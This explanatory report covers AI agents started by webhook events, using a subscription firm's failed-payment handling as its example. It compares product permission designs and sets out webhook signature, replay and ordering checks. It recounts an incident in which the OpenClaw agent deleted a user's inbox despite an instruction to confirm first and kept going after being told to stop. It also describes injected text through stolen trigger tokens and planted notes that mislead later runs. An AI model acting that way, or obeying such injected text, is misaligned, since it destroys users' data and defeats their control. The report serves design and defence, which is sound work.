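# AI agents that act on webhook events in a user's name: triggers, permissions and failures

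## How an outside event starts an AI agent

An event-driven AI agent is software that starts work when another computer system reports an event, such as a failed card payment or a new file in a shared folder. The agent reads the report and acts on it through accounts that belong to a person or a company. Unlike a chatbot, it may run without anyone typing a request or reading a reply. Such products are already on the market. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* explains how to connect outside events to agents in Copilot Studio, the company's tool for building agents. *Webhooks for your AI agents* (Allam, 2026) announced a similar feature for Trigger.dev, a service that runs agents for software developers, and listed billing agents that respond to payment events among its uses.

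### From the event to its effects

An event is something that happened in another system, such as a card being declined. That system usually reports the event with a webhook, an HTTP request (the kind of message a browser sends to fetch a page) to the receiving system's address. Without webhooks, the receiving system would have to check for changes every few minutes. Jeff Lindsay coined the word in 2007 from "hook", a programmers' term for a point where outside code can attach to a program. The data a webhook carries about the event is called the payload, and is usually a list of named fields with their values.

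In this report, an AI agent is a language model with standing instructions and a set of tools, which are operations it can request. The model only produces text, so to send an email it writes a request, and the runtime sends the email. The runtime is the software that starts the agent, gives it tools and credentials, and carries out its actions. It also stores the triggers, which are the rules that determine which events start the agent. A run is one execution, from the trigger to the last action. It is unattended if no person is present to see or approve the steps.

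A failed card payment goes through these stages:

1. A bank declines a subscriber's card, and the payment provider records the failure.
2. The provider sends a webhook to an address that the firm registered in advance.
3. The runtime checks the request's signature, looks for duplicates, stores the payload and confirms receipt to the provider.
4. The runtime compares the event with its triggers and starts a run of each agent whose trigger matches.
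5. The agent reads the payload together with its instructions.
6. The agent proposes an action by naming a tool and filling in the details, such as the address and text of an email.
7. The runtime applies any pre-action check, a test that the proposed action must pass, and then carries out the action.
8. The email reaches the customer, the card issuer receives a new charge, or the customer loses access to the service.

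The agent can act several times within one run. After each action the runtime returns the result, such as the customer's record, and the agent chooses its next action until it has nothing left to do. Trigger.dev receives and matches events in the order described above, and according to Allam, one webhook there can start up to 25 different agents. The provider receives confirmation before any agent starts, so successful deliveries in the log are not evidence that anything has been done about the failed payments.

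Copilot Studio differs slightly in that the message its trigger sends to the agent can include instructions from the agent's author alongside the event's data. Microsoft recommends including instructions for agents with several triggers, because each kind of event can then have its own.

### A subscription firm's failed payments

A hypothetical firm has 10,000 subscribers who each pay $49 a month by card. Assuming 4% of charges fail, the firm has 400 failed charges a month, worth $19,600. It collects payments through Stripe, a payment provider, and its agent starts when Stripe reports a failure. The agent can read the customer's record, send an email, retry the charge and suspend access.

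The 400 events include only first failures. According to Stripe's *Automate payment retries*, new accounts have automatic retries switched on, with up to eight attempts in two weeks, and Stripe sends the same type of notice for a failed retry as for a first failure. If every retry failed for every customer, the firm would receive as many as 3,600 notices for its 400 unpaid invoices. A trigger that matches only the first attempt keeps the number of runs at 400.

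The automatic retries also make it harder to tell how much money such an agent brings in. Some of the $19,600 would come in without it, since some cards work on the second or third attempt. A fair estimate would compare similar customers with and without the agent, rather than count everything customers paid after the agent wrote to them.

The firm is the agent's user, so the agent works with the firm's permissions and in its name. A grant is the user's permission for the agent to use an account or service, and its scope is the set of operations it allows. For example, a grant over the firm's Stripe account might let the agent retry a charge but not issue refunds. An external effect is a change outside the runtime, such as a sent email, a charge or a closed account. Reading a record has no external effect, but the agent's other three tools all have effects that reach the customer, who gave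 the agent no instructions and may not know it exists.

Customers could have their own agents. A customer's agent might start on a notice from the bank, then enter a new card number on the firm's website or move money from savings so that the next payment attempt succeeds. It acts in the customer's name, with permission to use the customer's cards and accounts, and any money it spends by mistake is the customer's. The firm's agent has none of those permissions. It can charge the card on file and ask for a different one, but it cannot add money to the customer's bank account.

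### What the notification contains

Stripe's notice of a failed subscription payment has the type `invoice.payment_failed`. It consists of an outer envelope with a full copy of the invoice inside. Stripe's *The Event object* defines the envelope for events of every type, and *The Invoice object* lists the invoice's fields. The table shows the fields that matter most to an agent, with invented values for one of the firm's customers.

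| Field | Content | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| `id` | Unique identifier of the event | evt_001 |
| `type` | Kind of event | invoice.payment_failed |
| `created` | Time of creation, in seconds since the start of 1970 | 1793523600 (1 November 2026, 09:00 UTC) |
| `livemode` | True for live data, false for test data | true |
| `request` | The request that caused the event; its ID is empty if Stripe acted automatically | empty ID |
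| `pending_webhooks` | Number of webhooks still awaiting successful delivery | 1 |
| `data.object` | The invoice, with the fields below | |
| `customer`, `customer_name`, `customer_email` | The customer's ID, name and email address | cus_001, Ana Ruiz, ana@example.com |
| `amount_due`, `currency` | The sum owed, in the smallest unit of the currency | 4900, usd ($49.00) |
| `billing_reason` | Why the invoice exists | subscription_cycle (a regular renewal) |
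| `status` | State of the invoice | open |
| `attempt_count` | Payment attempts so far, by the count of the retry schedule | 1 |
| `next_payment_attempt` | Time of the next automatic attempt | 1793782800 (4 November 2026, 09:00 UTC) |
| `hosted_invoice_url` | Link to a page where the customer can see and pay the invoice | a web address |
| `parent` | Details of the subscription behind the invoice, with its ID | sub_001 |

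The contents of `data` never change after Stripe creates the event, so a customer who pays ten minutes later still appears there as owing $49.

An agent can easily misread `attempt_count`. The first attempt counts, whoever makes it, but after that only automatic retries raise the number. If the firm's agent retries Ana Ruiz's card twice on its own initiative, the count in the next notice will not include those two attempts. For firms that use Stripe's automations feature, Stripe leaves `next_payment_attempt` unset in this notice and puts the date in a separate `invoice.updated` notice.

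The invoice also has no field for why the bank declined the card, which matters more for choosing a response. Stripe's *Card declines* directs developers to the PaymentIntent, Stripe's record of the effort to collect a payment, which holds a `decline_code` under `last_payment_error`. The firm's agent therefore has to make a second request before it can tell an expired card from an empty account, and it needs a grant that covers that request. The firm can instead start the agent on a different event, `payment_intent.payment_failed`, whose payload is the PaymentIntent itself.

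The invoice also lacks the subscription's status, which the agent needs before suspending anyone. Stripe, in *Using webhooks with subscriptions*, advises firms to contact the customer when a subscription becomes `past_due` and to revoke access when it becomes `canceled` or `unpaid`. The firm's settings determine which of these statuses a subscription has after the retries run out. An agent that suspended Ana Ruiz because of this first notice would act well before Stripe recommends.

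Other billing companies put different information in their notices. The notice in Lago's *How to handle the invoice.payment_failure webhook payload* includes the decline reason and the invoice and customer IDs, and the firm fetches the full invoice separately if it needs it. Chargebee's *payment_failed* notice contains the transaction, invoice, customer and subscription, including names and billing addresses. Paddle's *Subscription Payment Failed* notice includes the subscription's status, the next retry date and links for updating the card or cancelling, but no decline reason. A firm that switched between these companies would change the information its agent has at the start of a run, even if it kept the same instructions.

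### Fixed rules and agents

A firm can respond to failed payments without a language model by using a fixed rule, such as "if payment fails, send email 3". Pay, an open-source billing library for the Ruby programming language, works this way. Its payment-failure handler, shown in full on RubyDoc.info's *Class* page, is 16 lines of code. The handler looks up the subscription and stops if it finds none. Otherwise, if the firm has payment-failure emails switched on, it sends one standard message without checking why the payment failed.

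An agent starts from the same notice but has a goal and several tools instead of one prescribed step. In *An agent on every payment event*, Connic advertises an agent that reads the decline code, considers how much the customer is worth to the firm, and writes a different email for an expired card than for insufficient funds. This vendor's description is not evidence that more customers pay.

It is sensible to treat an expired card differently from insufficient funds. For an expired card, Stripe recommends using another card, so the firm's agent should ask Ana Ruiz for one at once and not retry the old one. Insufficient funds can be temporary. Stripe suggests another payment method here too, but the same card may work after payday, and for direct debits Stripe lists insufficient funds as the failure it will retry. The agent could reasonably tell her that the next attempt is on 4 November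 and that she doesn't need to do anything if the money will be there by then.

In many of the 400 cases, though, the agent would have little information about why the payment failed. According to Stripe, card issuers put most declines under a generic code and discuss the specifics only with the cardholder. Stripe also tells firms to withhold the reason from the customer and present the failure as a generic decline if the card has been reported lost or stolen, or if Stripe suspects fraud. An agent that followed the instruction "explain to the customer why the payment failed" would break that rule in those cases.

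A fixed rule can also distinguish an expired card from insufficient funds. Stripe lists about 50 decline codes, and a programmer could write a table with a response for each in an afternoon. An agent is justified only when the right response depends on facts outside that table. Suppose Ana Ruiz told the firm's support desk yesterday that her bank had replaced her card and the new one would arrive on Thursday. An agent that reads her record can wait until Friday to send a short reminder. The table doesn't account for her message, so she gets the standard email about her expired card a day after she explained the problem.

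This flexibility makes an agent less predictable than a fixed rule. The firm can read a rule and know what all 400 customers will receive, but it can only test an agent on a sample of cases. A language model may respond differently to two customers in the same position, or to the same customer on two occasions. If the agent chose badly in one run out of a hundred, four customers a month, whom the firm could not identify beforehand, would get the wrong email, an unwanted charge or a locked account.

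The list of tools limits what the agent can do. Microsoft says that an agent in Copilot Studio can choose only among the actions its author defined. The firm's agent cannot issue a refund if it has no refund tool. But the agent decides which of its tools to use, in what order and with what details, so if an email tool leaves the text blank, the agent can write anything there.

Microsoft warns that conflicts between an agent's general instructions and those that arrive with the payload can cause errors or unexpected results. Agents can also struggle to complete many actions in a row reliably, so Microsoft recommends fewer than 15. If an agent still fails to call the expected action, Microsoft suggests building the task as a flow in Power Automate, its product for automated workflows, and giving the agent that flow as a single action. The subscription firm could handle suspensions this way: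 the agent would request one, and a fixed rule would check whether the subscription was `canceled` or `unpaid` before it went ahead.

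## What agents may do when nobody is present

The subscription firm's agent does little harm if it reads the wrong customer's record, but if it suspends the wrong customer, she loses a service she has paid for, and in an unattended run the firm may not notice until she complains. An agent's freedom should therefore depend on the action, and current products set quite different limits.

### A scale of actions

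When nobody is watching, what matters most about an action is how far its effects reach and how easily someone can undo them. The table orders actions roughly by both, with examples from the case of Ana Ruiz, the customer whose card failed.

| Action | Example | Who feels the effect | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Fetch her record and the decline code | Nobody outside the run | Nothing to undo, though the data may stay in the run's log |
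| Private notes | Save "new card arrives on Thursday" | The agent's own later runs | Delete the note |
| Drafts | Write an email and leave it for an employee | The employee | Discard the draft |
| Internal changes | Mark her account "waiting for new card" | Staff and software that use the record | Restore the old value |
| Messages to others | Email her about the failed payment | Ana Ruiz | Send a correction; the email itself stays in her inbox |
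| Money, access or deletion | Retry the $49 charge, or suspend her access | Ana Ruiz and her bank | Refund the charge or restore access; deleted data may be gone for good |

The agent's four tools cover only the two ends of this scale: reading, the mildest action in the table, and emails, charges and suspensions, which take up the last two rows. The firm could replace the tool that sends emails with one that saves drafts for an employee to check. At a minute each, 400 drafts a month would take less than seven hours. Customers would hear from the firm a few hours later, which matters little when the next automatic attempt on Ana Ruiz's card is three days away.

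The order is only approximate, because the details of an action can matter more than its type. A plain reminder does little harm even if it is unnecessary, but an email that promised her two free months would cost the firm $98, twice as much as refunding a mistaken charge. A refund would not return any overdraft fee that her bank took, and an employee would have to make it because the agent has no refund tool. The firm can restore suspended access within minutes, but she will still have lost the evening when she wanted to use the service.

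Internal changes can also have external effects. If the firm's website locks out every account marked "overdue", an agent that can edit that mark can suspend customers without a suspension tool. The firm should therefore place an action on the scale by its final effect. Even reading carries some risk, since an agent can repeat what it has read in something it writes later. Microsoft warns that payloads may contain sensitive information, which an agent can then output through its actions.

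Repetition makes every level more serious. An employee who misunderstands the refund policy might write five wrong emails before a colleague notices. An agent with the same misunderstanding could write to all 400 customers, and could do it in one morning if most subscriptions renew on the first of the month.

### Claude Code routines

The programming agents Claude Code and Cursor work mainly on repositories, which hold a project's code and the history of its changes. A programmer usually makes changes on a branch, a separate copy of the code within the repository, and then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main version. On the scale above, an unmerged branch is a draft. A merge is at least an internal change, and it reaches customers if the firm's systems automatically release the main version.

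A routine in Claude Code is a saved set of instructions, plus the repositories and outside services the agent may use. It can start on a schedule, on a request to its own web address, or on an event, such as a new pull request, on GitHub, a website where programmers store and review code. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, described the feature as a research preview in its documentation as of July 2026.

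No approval prompts appear during a run, so all the limits come from choices the user made beforehand. By default, the agent can push changes only to branches whose names begin with `claude/`, which keeps it from accidentally changing the main version of the code. The user can lift this limit for any repository with a single setting.

The limits on other services are much looser. Connectors link a user's Claude account to services such as Slack, a workplace chat program. A new routine includes every connector on the account unless the user removes some, and the agent can use all the tools in each included connector without asking, including tools that write. Suppose a developer has connected Slack and an issue tracker for other work, then creates a routine that checks documentation once a week. Unless she removes those connectors from the routine, it can also post in Slack and change issues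 in the tracker.

Anthropic also restricts which internet addresses a routine can reach. The default list allows common developer services, and requests to other addresses fail. The list does not apply to connectors because their traffic passes through Anthropic's own servers, so it would block an upload to an unknown website but not a message sent through a connector to the wrong Slack channel.

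Most of the uses Anthropic suggests involve much less than a routine could do. In one example, a monitoring tool reports a fault and the agent opens a draft pull request with a proposed fix for the on-call engineer to review. Users have to read the transcript to find out whether the agent did its task, because a green status in the list of runs means only that the session ended without an infrastructure error.

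### Cursor Automations

Cursor's equivalent has a longer list of triggers, including GitHub, Slack and webhooks from other systems. According to Cursor's *Automations*, as it stood on 22 November 2026, every automation can by default open pull requests, keep notes for later runs and operate a computer. The user must switch on the tools for commenting on pull requests, requesting reviewers, and reading or posting in Slack. Approving a pull request requires a further permission. A user can also connect an MCP server, a program that gives an agent tools from an outside service. The agent then gets every tool on that server.

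Pull requests and notes are both low on the scale. A computer is higher because it includes a browser, and an agent can use that to do whatever the signed-in websites allow. This makes the list of tools a poor guide to what the agent can do. If a subscription firm left the browser signed in to its administration pages, for example, the agent could suspend a customer there without having a tool for suspending customers.

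Cursor warns that untrusted input may lead an automation to save misleading or malicious notes that affect later runs. For example, a customer might tell the firm's support desk that "billing agreed I don't have to pay until spring." If the failed-payment agent saved this as a fact, the mistake would not appear until a month later, when the agent left the next unpaid invoice alone. Users can view and edit an automation's notes, so checking them regularly would help.

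Cursor also won't start an automation when someone opens a pull request from a fork, which is a separate copy of a repository, often controlled by an outsider. Cursor considers it unsafe to run outside code with the repository's permissions. Triggers for merged pull requests still work, since by then the change is part of the project. Otherwise, someone has to push the branch to the repository itself before an automation will run on it.

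A pull request serves as a draft only if somebody reviews it. Cursor offers an agent that can approve low-risk changes. If a team used it alongside an automation, a change could pass review without any person having read it.

### Copilot Studio and ChatGPT's event-triggered tasks

An agent in Copilot Studio can use only the actions its author has defined, so a new agent can do nothing until its author adds some. The author can also fix the details of an action in advance. In documentation from May 2026 or earlier, Microsoft recommends this to help agents fill in forms correctly, but it also limits what an agent can do. If the subscription firm fixed its own billing team as the recipient of an alert, the agent could write anything in the alert but could not send it to a customer.

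A Copilot Studio agent doesn't react to a new trigger until its author publishes the agent, and then it reacts every time the trigger fires. If an action needs a login that the agent lacks, the agent asks the user for it and the run cannot continue. Microsoft therefore tells authors who want unattended runs to set up a working login for every action beforehand. Administrators can block event triggers.

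ChatGPT gained event triggers more recently. In June 2026, CMOtech US reported that its scheduled tasks did not support webhooks. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* described tasks that start on events, but only from Gmail, Slack or GitHub. Stripe's notice of a failed payment could not start a task directly. If a customer like Ana Ruiz gets email alerts from her bank in Gmail, those could start one, because a task can watch for messages from a particular sender. A bank account linked to ChatGPT's finance feature could not, because it is not a supported source of events.

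According to OpenAI, a task may need approval to send a message or change data in another service, depending on the permissions. If approval is needed, the task pauses until the user reviews the action. Ana Ruiz's task might read the bank's alert at three in the morning, draft a message to the firm and wait for her to approve it at breakfast. All of a user's event-triggered tasks share the limit of 30 runs an hour. The daily limit of 720 runs is no stricter, since it equals 30 runs an hour for 24 hours. In Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces, an administrator has to allow event-triggered tasks before anyone can create them.

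OpenAI also advises users to test a task's instructions in an ordinary chat first and to check its first few runs. This is sensible for any unattended agent, but a few good runs cannot rule out a mistake that happens once in a hundred runs.

### OpenAI's dots

OpenAI launched dots on 29 September 2026 and describes them in *Introducing dots* as always-on agents that can handle almost any task. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), each dot has its own computer and works across the apps its user connects. A dot does the work its user assigns or schedules, but it also looks for useful information nobody asked for, which OpenAI calls proactive research.

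Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, published a day after the launch, quotes OpenAI's help page on the limits of this unprompted research. The dot can read connected sources that it has permission to use, and it can save private notes. Its research tools cannot directly send messages to other people, change content through plugins, or control a browser or computer. Users can adjust much of what a dot does on its own through settings called Custom Rules, but neither they nor the dot can lift this restriction.

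The rule therefore stops at the second level of the scale. Even at that level, users had incomplete control at launch. Search Engine Journal found that they could not view or edit individual memories, and that disconnecting an app did not erase what the dot had saved from it. To remove one memory, a user had to reset the dot, which also deleted its conversations and scheduled tasks.

Because of the word "directly", the rule covers the research but not everything that follows from it. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* repeats an example from OpenAI in which a tester's dot found that an article had gone unbilled, drew up the invoice and, with the tester's approval, sent it to the publication. A discovery can therefore lead to an action high on the scale, where the ordinary approval rules protect the user.

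Those ordinary rules also cover assigned and scheduled work, during which a dot can use its browser and computer. A dot needs the user's explicit consent to change passwords or permanently delete data, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push*. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* adds that a purchase through ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment feature, needs approval and a biometric check, but that a dot can also make approved purchases with cards saved on shops' websites. If Ana Ruiz had a dot, it could find the firm's email overnight and make a note of it, but it could pay the $49 only after she approved.

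Text messaging has a narrower limit. OpenAI began to let dots send texts in October, and its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) specify that a dot can text only its own user. A dot might annoy its user with a badly judged text, but it cannot send one to her employer.

OpenAI released dots more widely on 2 December 2026. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026) quotes the company's claim that dots had become less likely to ask for permission that users had already given, while still checking before important actions. RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) reports that available plugins had grown from more than 4,000 in September to more than 10,000. Enterprise customers at first had to switch dots on but now had them by default, and a new view let users follow tasks and stop them. These changes let dots do more in assigned work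 with fewer interruptions. Neither outlet reported a change to the read-only rule, so the September wording is the latest on public record.

### How the designs compare

| Product and date of documentation | What starts a run | Reach by default | What is barred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code routines, July 2026 | Schedule, web request or GitHub event | Chosen repositories and every tool of every connector on the account | Uploads outside `claude/` branches and requests to unlisted addresses, unless the user lifts these limits |
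| Cursor Automations, 22 November 2026 | Schedule, webhook, or event from GitHub, Slack and other services | Pull requests, notes and a computer with a browser | Runs on unmerged pull requests from forks |
| Copilot Studio, May 2026 | Schedule, or event in a Microsoft or partner service | Nothing until the author adds actions | Any action the author has not defined |
| ChatGPT event-triggered tasks, 18 November 2026 | Gmail, Slack or GitHub event | Connected apps, within the user's permissions; some actions wait for approval | Events from other services |
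| Dots' unprompted research, 30 September 2026 | The dot itself | Reading and private notes | Messages to others, changes through plugins, control of a browser or computer |

The defaults matter because many users will never change them. A user who keeps them gets a Claude Code routine with all her connectors, but a Copilot Studio agent that can do nothing. The read-only rule for dots' research is stricter than a default because users cannot loosen it.

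### Limiting tools and limiting actions

A designer can limit an unattended agent by withholding tools before the run or by checking each proposed action during it. Claude Code routines and dots' unprompted research rely on limits set before the run. ChatGPT's event-triggered tasks and dots' assigned work add approvals during the run.

The main advantage of withholding a tool is that it works no matter what the model reads or misunderstands. The model may not follow an instruction, as happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. She had told OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, to confirm before acting. It began deleting the messages in her inbox anyway, according to Krebs on Security's *How AI Assistants are Moving the Security Goalposts* (2026). She used her phone to order it to stop, but it didn't,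 and she had to run to the computer.

This is one user's account, so it doesn't show how often agents ignore such instructions. But Yue, an expert who was watching the agent, still could not stop it in time, and nobody would have tried to stop it during an unattended run. An agent that could read and label her messages but had no tool for deleting them could not have emptied the inbox, however it interpreted her instruction.

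The same problem can affect limits that users write in plain language. Companies that build OpenAI's workspace agents in ChatGPT Enterprise can restrict the agents' reading and writing, and can also type in rules, such as one that allows outgoing email only to a single company's domain. That rule is a real limit if software checks every address before an email leaves. If the rule is only part of the model's instructions, the company has roughly the protection that Yue had.

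Withholding a tool, however, prevents its good uses as well as its bad ones. The tool that could charge Ana Ruiz's card the day after payday could also charge it ten minutes after the bank declined it. A check during the run can be based on the amount, the recipient and the time since the last attempt. If a person has to approve every email, the agent saves the firm only the time spent writing. A second model can do the checking without making the run wait for a person, but it can make mistakes of its own.

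Narrower tools avoid part of this dilemma. The firm could build a retry tool that accepts only an invoice number, charges exactly the amount due and refuses a second attempt within three days. It could also drop the retry tool and lose little, since Stripe already retries failed payments automatically. The email tool could take the address from the customer's record, so that the agent never chooses the recipient. The fixed check of the subscription's status would still run before any suspension. These limits would leave mainly the text of the email to the agent's judgment, and no choice of tools will prevent it from offering Ana Ruiz two free months.

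## Checking that an event is real, new and current

Even an agent with well-chosen tools will do the wrong thing if the event that started it is fake, repeated or out of date. Stripe can only deliver webhooks to an address on the public internet, so anyone who learns the address can send a false notice to it. The runtime therefore checks each request in several steps before the model reads anything.

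| Step | What the runtime does | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Take the raw body | Keeps the request's bytes exactly as they arrived | Rejection of genuine events |
| 2. Verify the signature | Recomputes it with a shared secret and compares | Forged or altered events |
| 3. Check the timestamp | Rejects signatures more than a few minutes old | Old requests sent again |
| 4. Look up the event ID | Searches its record of earlier events | Two runs for one event |
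| 5. Store the event | Saves it in a database | Loss of the event in a crash |
| 6. Acknowledge it | Returns a success code to the provider | Needless retries |
| 7. Filter it | Compares it with the triggers | Runs for irrelevant events |
| 8. Start a run | Takes the event from a queue and starts the agent | Overload |

### How the signature works

When the firm registers its address, Stripe generates a signing secret, a random string that only Stripe and the firm should have. For each delivery, Stripe computes a signature with this formula:

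`signature = HMAC-SHA256(key = signing secret, message = timestamp + "." + raw body)`

SHA-256 is a hash function that turns text of any length into a 256-bit fingerprint. Anyone can compute a plain hash, but HMAC mixes a secret key into the calculation, so only someone with the key can produce the right result for a given message. Stripe puts the timestamp and the signature in a request header, and the runtime repeats the calculation and compares its result with the signature. If an attacker changed the `amount_due` on Ana Ruiz's invoice from 4900 to 490000, the two would no longer match, and the attacker could not compute a new signature without the key.

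The runtime needs the raw body because the signature depends on its exact bytes. `{"amount_due": 4900}` and `{"amount_due":4900}` contain the same data, but the missing space gives them different signatures. Many web frameworks convert a request into a data structure as soon as it arrives. If the runtime turned that structure back into text to check the signature, a change in spacing would make it reject a genuine event.

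An ordinary signature comparison stops at the first wrong character, so an attacker who measured response times precisely could work out the correct signature one character at a time. Stripe tells developers to use a comparison that always takes the same time.

The signature covers only the timestamp and the body. Cloudflare's *Webhooks*, a guide for developers who build agents on the company's servers, warns that a body signature does not authenticate the web address or unrelated headers. If the firm keeps a separate agent for each customer and puts the customer's ID in the address, a genuine notice about Ana Ruiz sent to another customer's address would pass the signature check and reach the wrong agent. Cloudflare recommends choosing the agent from the verified payload, or at least comparing the customer ID in the payload with the one in the address and rejecting a mismatch.

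Other providers use different methods. Allam (2026), in *How we built webhooks (the second time)*, reports a survey of 54 providers. It found that 63% use HMAC signatures, a fifth only include a shared secret in a header, 4% rely on a secret in the web address, and 13% use other methods. Protection is therefore uneven in a runtime that accepts events from many services, and a firm should check the method for each service it connects.

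### Why an old request fails

In a replay attack, an attacker copies a genuine request, for example from a server's log, and sends it again unchanged. The signature is still valid, but checking the timestamp can stop the attack. Stripe's software libraries reject a signature if its timestamp is more than five minutes from the current time, and the attacker cannot substitute a newer timestamp because it is part of the signed message.

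Developers can change the five-minute limit, but setting it to 0 turns the check off instead of making it stricter. The server's clock also has to be accurate. If it ran six minutes fast, the firm would reject every genuine webhook.

The five-minute limit runs from the delivery attempt, not from the event. Stripe creates a new timestamp and signature for each attempt, so a notice that arrives two days late still passes. A runtime that applied the limit to the event's `created` field would discard any notice delayed by more than five minutes, and customers whose notices were held up by an outage would never hear about their failed payments.

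A copied request would still pass if the attacker sent it within the five minutes. The runtime can catch the copy by its event ID, which is already in the runtime's record. According to Allam, GitHub signs only the raw body, so its signatures don't expire and the runtime has to rely entirely on its record of earlier events to catch copies.

### Endpoints protected only by a token

Claude Code routines and Cursor's webhook triggers check for a bearer token instead of a signature. The token is a secret string that the sender includes with the request, and it works for anyone who has it. Anthropic gives each routine its own token, and Cursor generates a key for each automation.

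| | Signed webhook from Stripe | Request with a bearer token |
|---|---|---|
| What the sender transmits | A signature made with the secret | The secret itself |
| Link to the content | Valid for one body only | Valid for any body |
| Value of a copied request | None after five minutes or once the event is on record | Contains a token that works until the user replaces it |

Someone who steals a routine's token can start only that routine, as often as its run limits allow. The thief cannot change the routine's saved instructions or tools, but can write the text that accompanies them, which Anthropic passes to the agent without parsing. Since no approval prompts appear, the agent might follow that text using any of the routine's connectors, and any messages or code changes would carry the user's name.

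Cursor's key gives a thief similar powers. The sender of a request can put any text in its `context` field, and the automation's agent receives that text along with its prompt. If the automation runs under a service account, an identity that belongs to the software and not to a person, the key can also retrieve the status and result of a run it started, so a thief could use it to get information as well as to send instructions. Cursor also accepts certain team-wide keys for automations of this kind, and a thief who stole one of those would have access to more than one automation.

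A stolen signing secret would be just as serious as a stolen token, because the thief could forge any event. But one careless log entry can expose a token, since every request includes it, while webhooks don't include the signing secret. Accepting requests only from permitted network addresses helps with both risks. Stripe publishes the addresses it sends from, and a Cursor team can set up a list of permitted addresses.

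The subscription firm could not send Stripe's webhooks directly to a Claude Code routine, because Stripe signs its webhooks but does not include the token the routine requires. The firm would need a small program in between to verify Stripe's signature and then call the routine. That program would also have to discard duplicate events, since every successful call starts a new session.

### Platforms that did not check

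A signature protects the receiver only if the receiver checks it. Until version 2.2.2, the Stripe trigger in n8n, an open-source platform for automated workflows, did not verify signatures. According to *CVE-2026-21894 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, n8n stored a signing secret from Stripe but never used it to check incoming requests. Anyone who knew the webhook's address could start a workflow with a fake payment event.

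The address contained a long random identifier that an outsider was unlikely to guess, which reduced the practical risk. In effect, n8n relied on a secret in the web address, as only 4% of Allam's providers do. Other n8n users with access to the workflow could see the address.

n8n had to fix the Stripe trigger again in June. MITRE's *n8n* (2026), a record in the public list of software flaws, reports that this trigger and the one for Microsoft Agent 365 did not validate incoming requests. The fixes came in versions 2.25.7 and 2.26.2. MITRE's record rates the flaw as medium, while GitLab's *CVE-2026-54308* (2026) uses an older scoring system and rates it as high. When the US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed it on 24 June, it recorded no exploitation.

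A firm should therefore test the signature check. It can send its own webhook address an event with a wrong signature, and if a run starts, the check is missing.

OpenClaw, the agent that began deleting Summer Yue's messages, could verify events from the chat service Telegram, but it might accept them unchecked if the user had not set a secret, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-25474 Detail*. Anyone who could reach the webhook address could then send a message that appeared to come from another Telegram user, including the agent's owner. Telegram webhooks were off by default, and version 2026.2.1 fixed the problem.

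NVD's *CVE-2026-26319 Detail* describes the same mistake in OpenClaw's optional plugin for voice calls. The phone service Telnyx signs its events, but the plugin accepted unsigned ones if the user had not entered Telnyx's public key. Such a system "fails open", meaning that it lets a request through when it cannot perform a check. By contrast, if Cursor cannot consult its list of permitted addresses, it refuses the request and tells the sender to retry. This may delay a genuine event, but an unattended agent should wait rather than act on an unverified one.

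### Why one event can arrive twice

A provider cannot always tell whether its webhook arrived. Suppose the runtime stores the notice about Ana Ruiz, but the connection breaks before the runtime's confirmation reaches Stripe. Stripe cannot distinguish this from a notice that never arrived. It sends the notice again because some events would otherwise be lost, and as a result some events arrive twice. This is called at-least-once delivery.

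Stripe retries a failed delivery for up to three days, with increasing gaps between attempts. An employee can also resend an event from Stripe's website for 15 days and from the command line for 30, and a successful manual resend does not cancel the automatic retries. The firm should therefore store event IDs for at least 30 days to recognize repeats. The record would be tiny even with all 3,600 possible notices a month.

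The record must also survive a restart. According to VulnCheck's *OpenClaw webhook replay attack via missing durable replay suppression*, OpenClaw kept no lasting record of events from the chat service Nextcloud Talk before version 2026.2.25, so it could process a correctly signed message twice.

 

The ID must also come from the signed part of the request. GitLab's *GHSA-gcj7-r3hg-m7w6* (2026) describes how OpenClaw's voice-call plugin handled events from Twilio, another phone service, by reading their IDs from an unsigned header. Anyone replaying a request could change that header and make an old event look new.

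Stripe sometimes creates two events with different IDs for the same occurrence. To catch these duplicates, it recommends comparing the event type and the ID of the object, which here is the invoice. This suits the subscription firm, which wants one run per unpaid invoice. A firm that wanted a run after every failed retry would also have to compare the attempt count, or it would discard real failures as duplicates.

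### Storing before confirming

The runtime should store an event before it confirms receipt. If it confirmed first and then crashed, Stripe would consider the event delivered and never send it again. But the runtime should not wait for the agent to finish before confirming, because a run can take minutes and Stripe would treat the delivery as failed if it got no reply in time. Trigger.dev avoids both problems by confirming receipt after it stores the event and before it starts a run, as Allam explains.

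The filter then selects the stored events that should start a run. For the firm, these are first failures only. Stripe advises firms to subscribe only to the event types they need, which keeps most irrelevant events from arriving.

### A failure notice that arrives after the payment

Stripe does not guarantee that events arrive in the order in which they happened. Suppose the firm's server is down when Ana Ruiz's card fails:

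| Time on 1 November (UTC) | What happens | Invoice status at Stripe |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The bank declines her card, and Stripe cannot deliver the failure notice | open |
| 09:20 | She pays with another card on the invoice page | paid |
| 09:21 | The server is working again and receives `invoice.paid` | paid |
| 10:00 | Stripe retries the failure notice, and the server receives it | paid |

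The notice that arrives at 10:00 passes every check. Its signature is valid, its timestamp is recent, the runtime has no record of its ID, and it matches the filter. But its payload still lists a $49 invoice as open, so an agent that relied on it would ask Ana Ruiz for money she paid 40 minutes earlier.

The runtime can prevent this by fetching the invoice from Stripe at the start of the run. The status is now `paid`, so the runtime ends the run without sending an email. If the invoice were still open, the agent would continue with the fetched copy instead of the payload.

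Sorting events by their `created` field would be less reliable. The field is recorded only to the second, so two events can share a timestamp, and Stripe warns developers not to use it for ordering. Sorting also fails if `invoice.paid` arrives late, because the runtime cannot sort an event it has not received.

The fetch should happen when the run starts, not when the webhook arrives, because an event may wait an hour in the queue. Ordinary code should do the fetch so that the model cannot skip it. If the fetch fails, the run should wait rather than use the payload. Ana Ruiz could still pay during the run, so a charge needs another check immediately beforehand.

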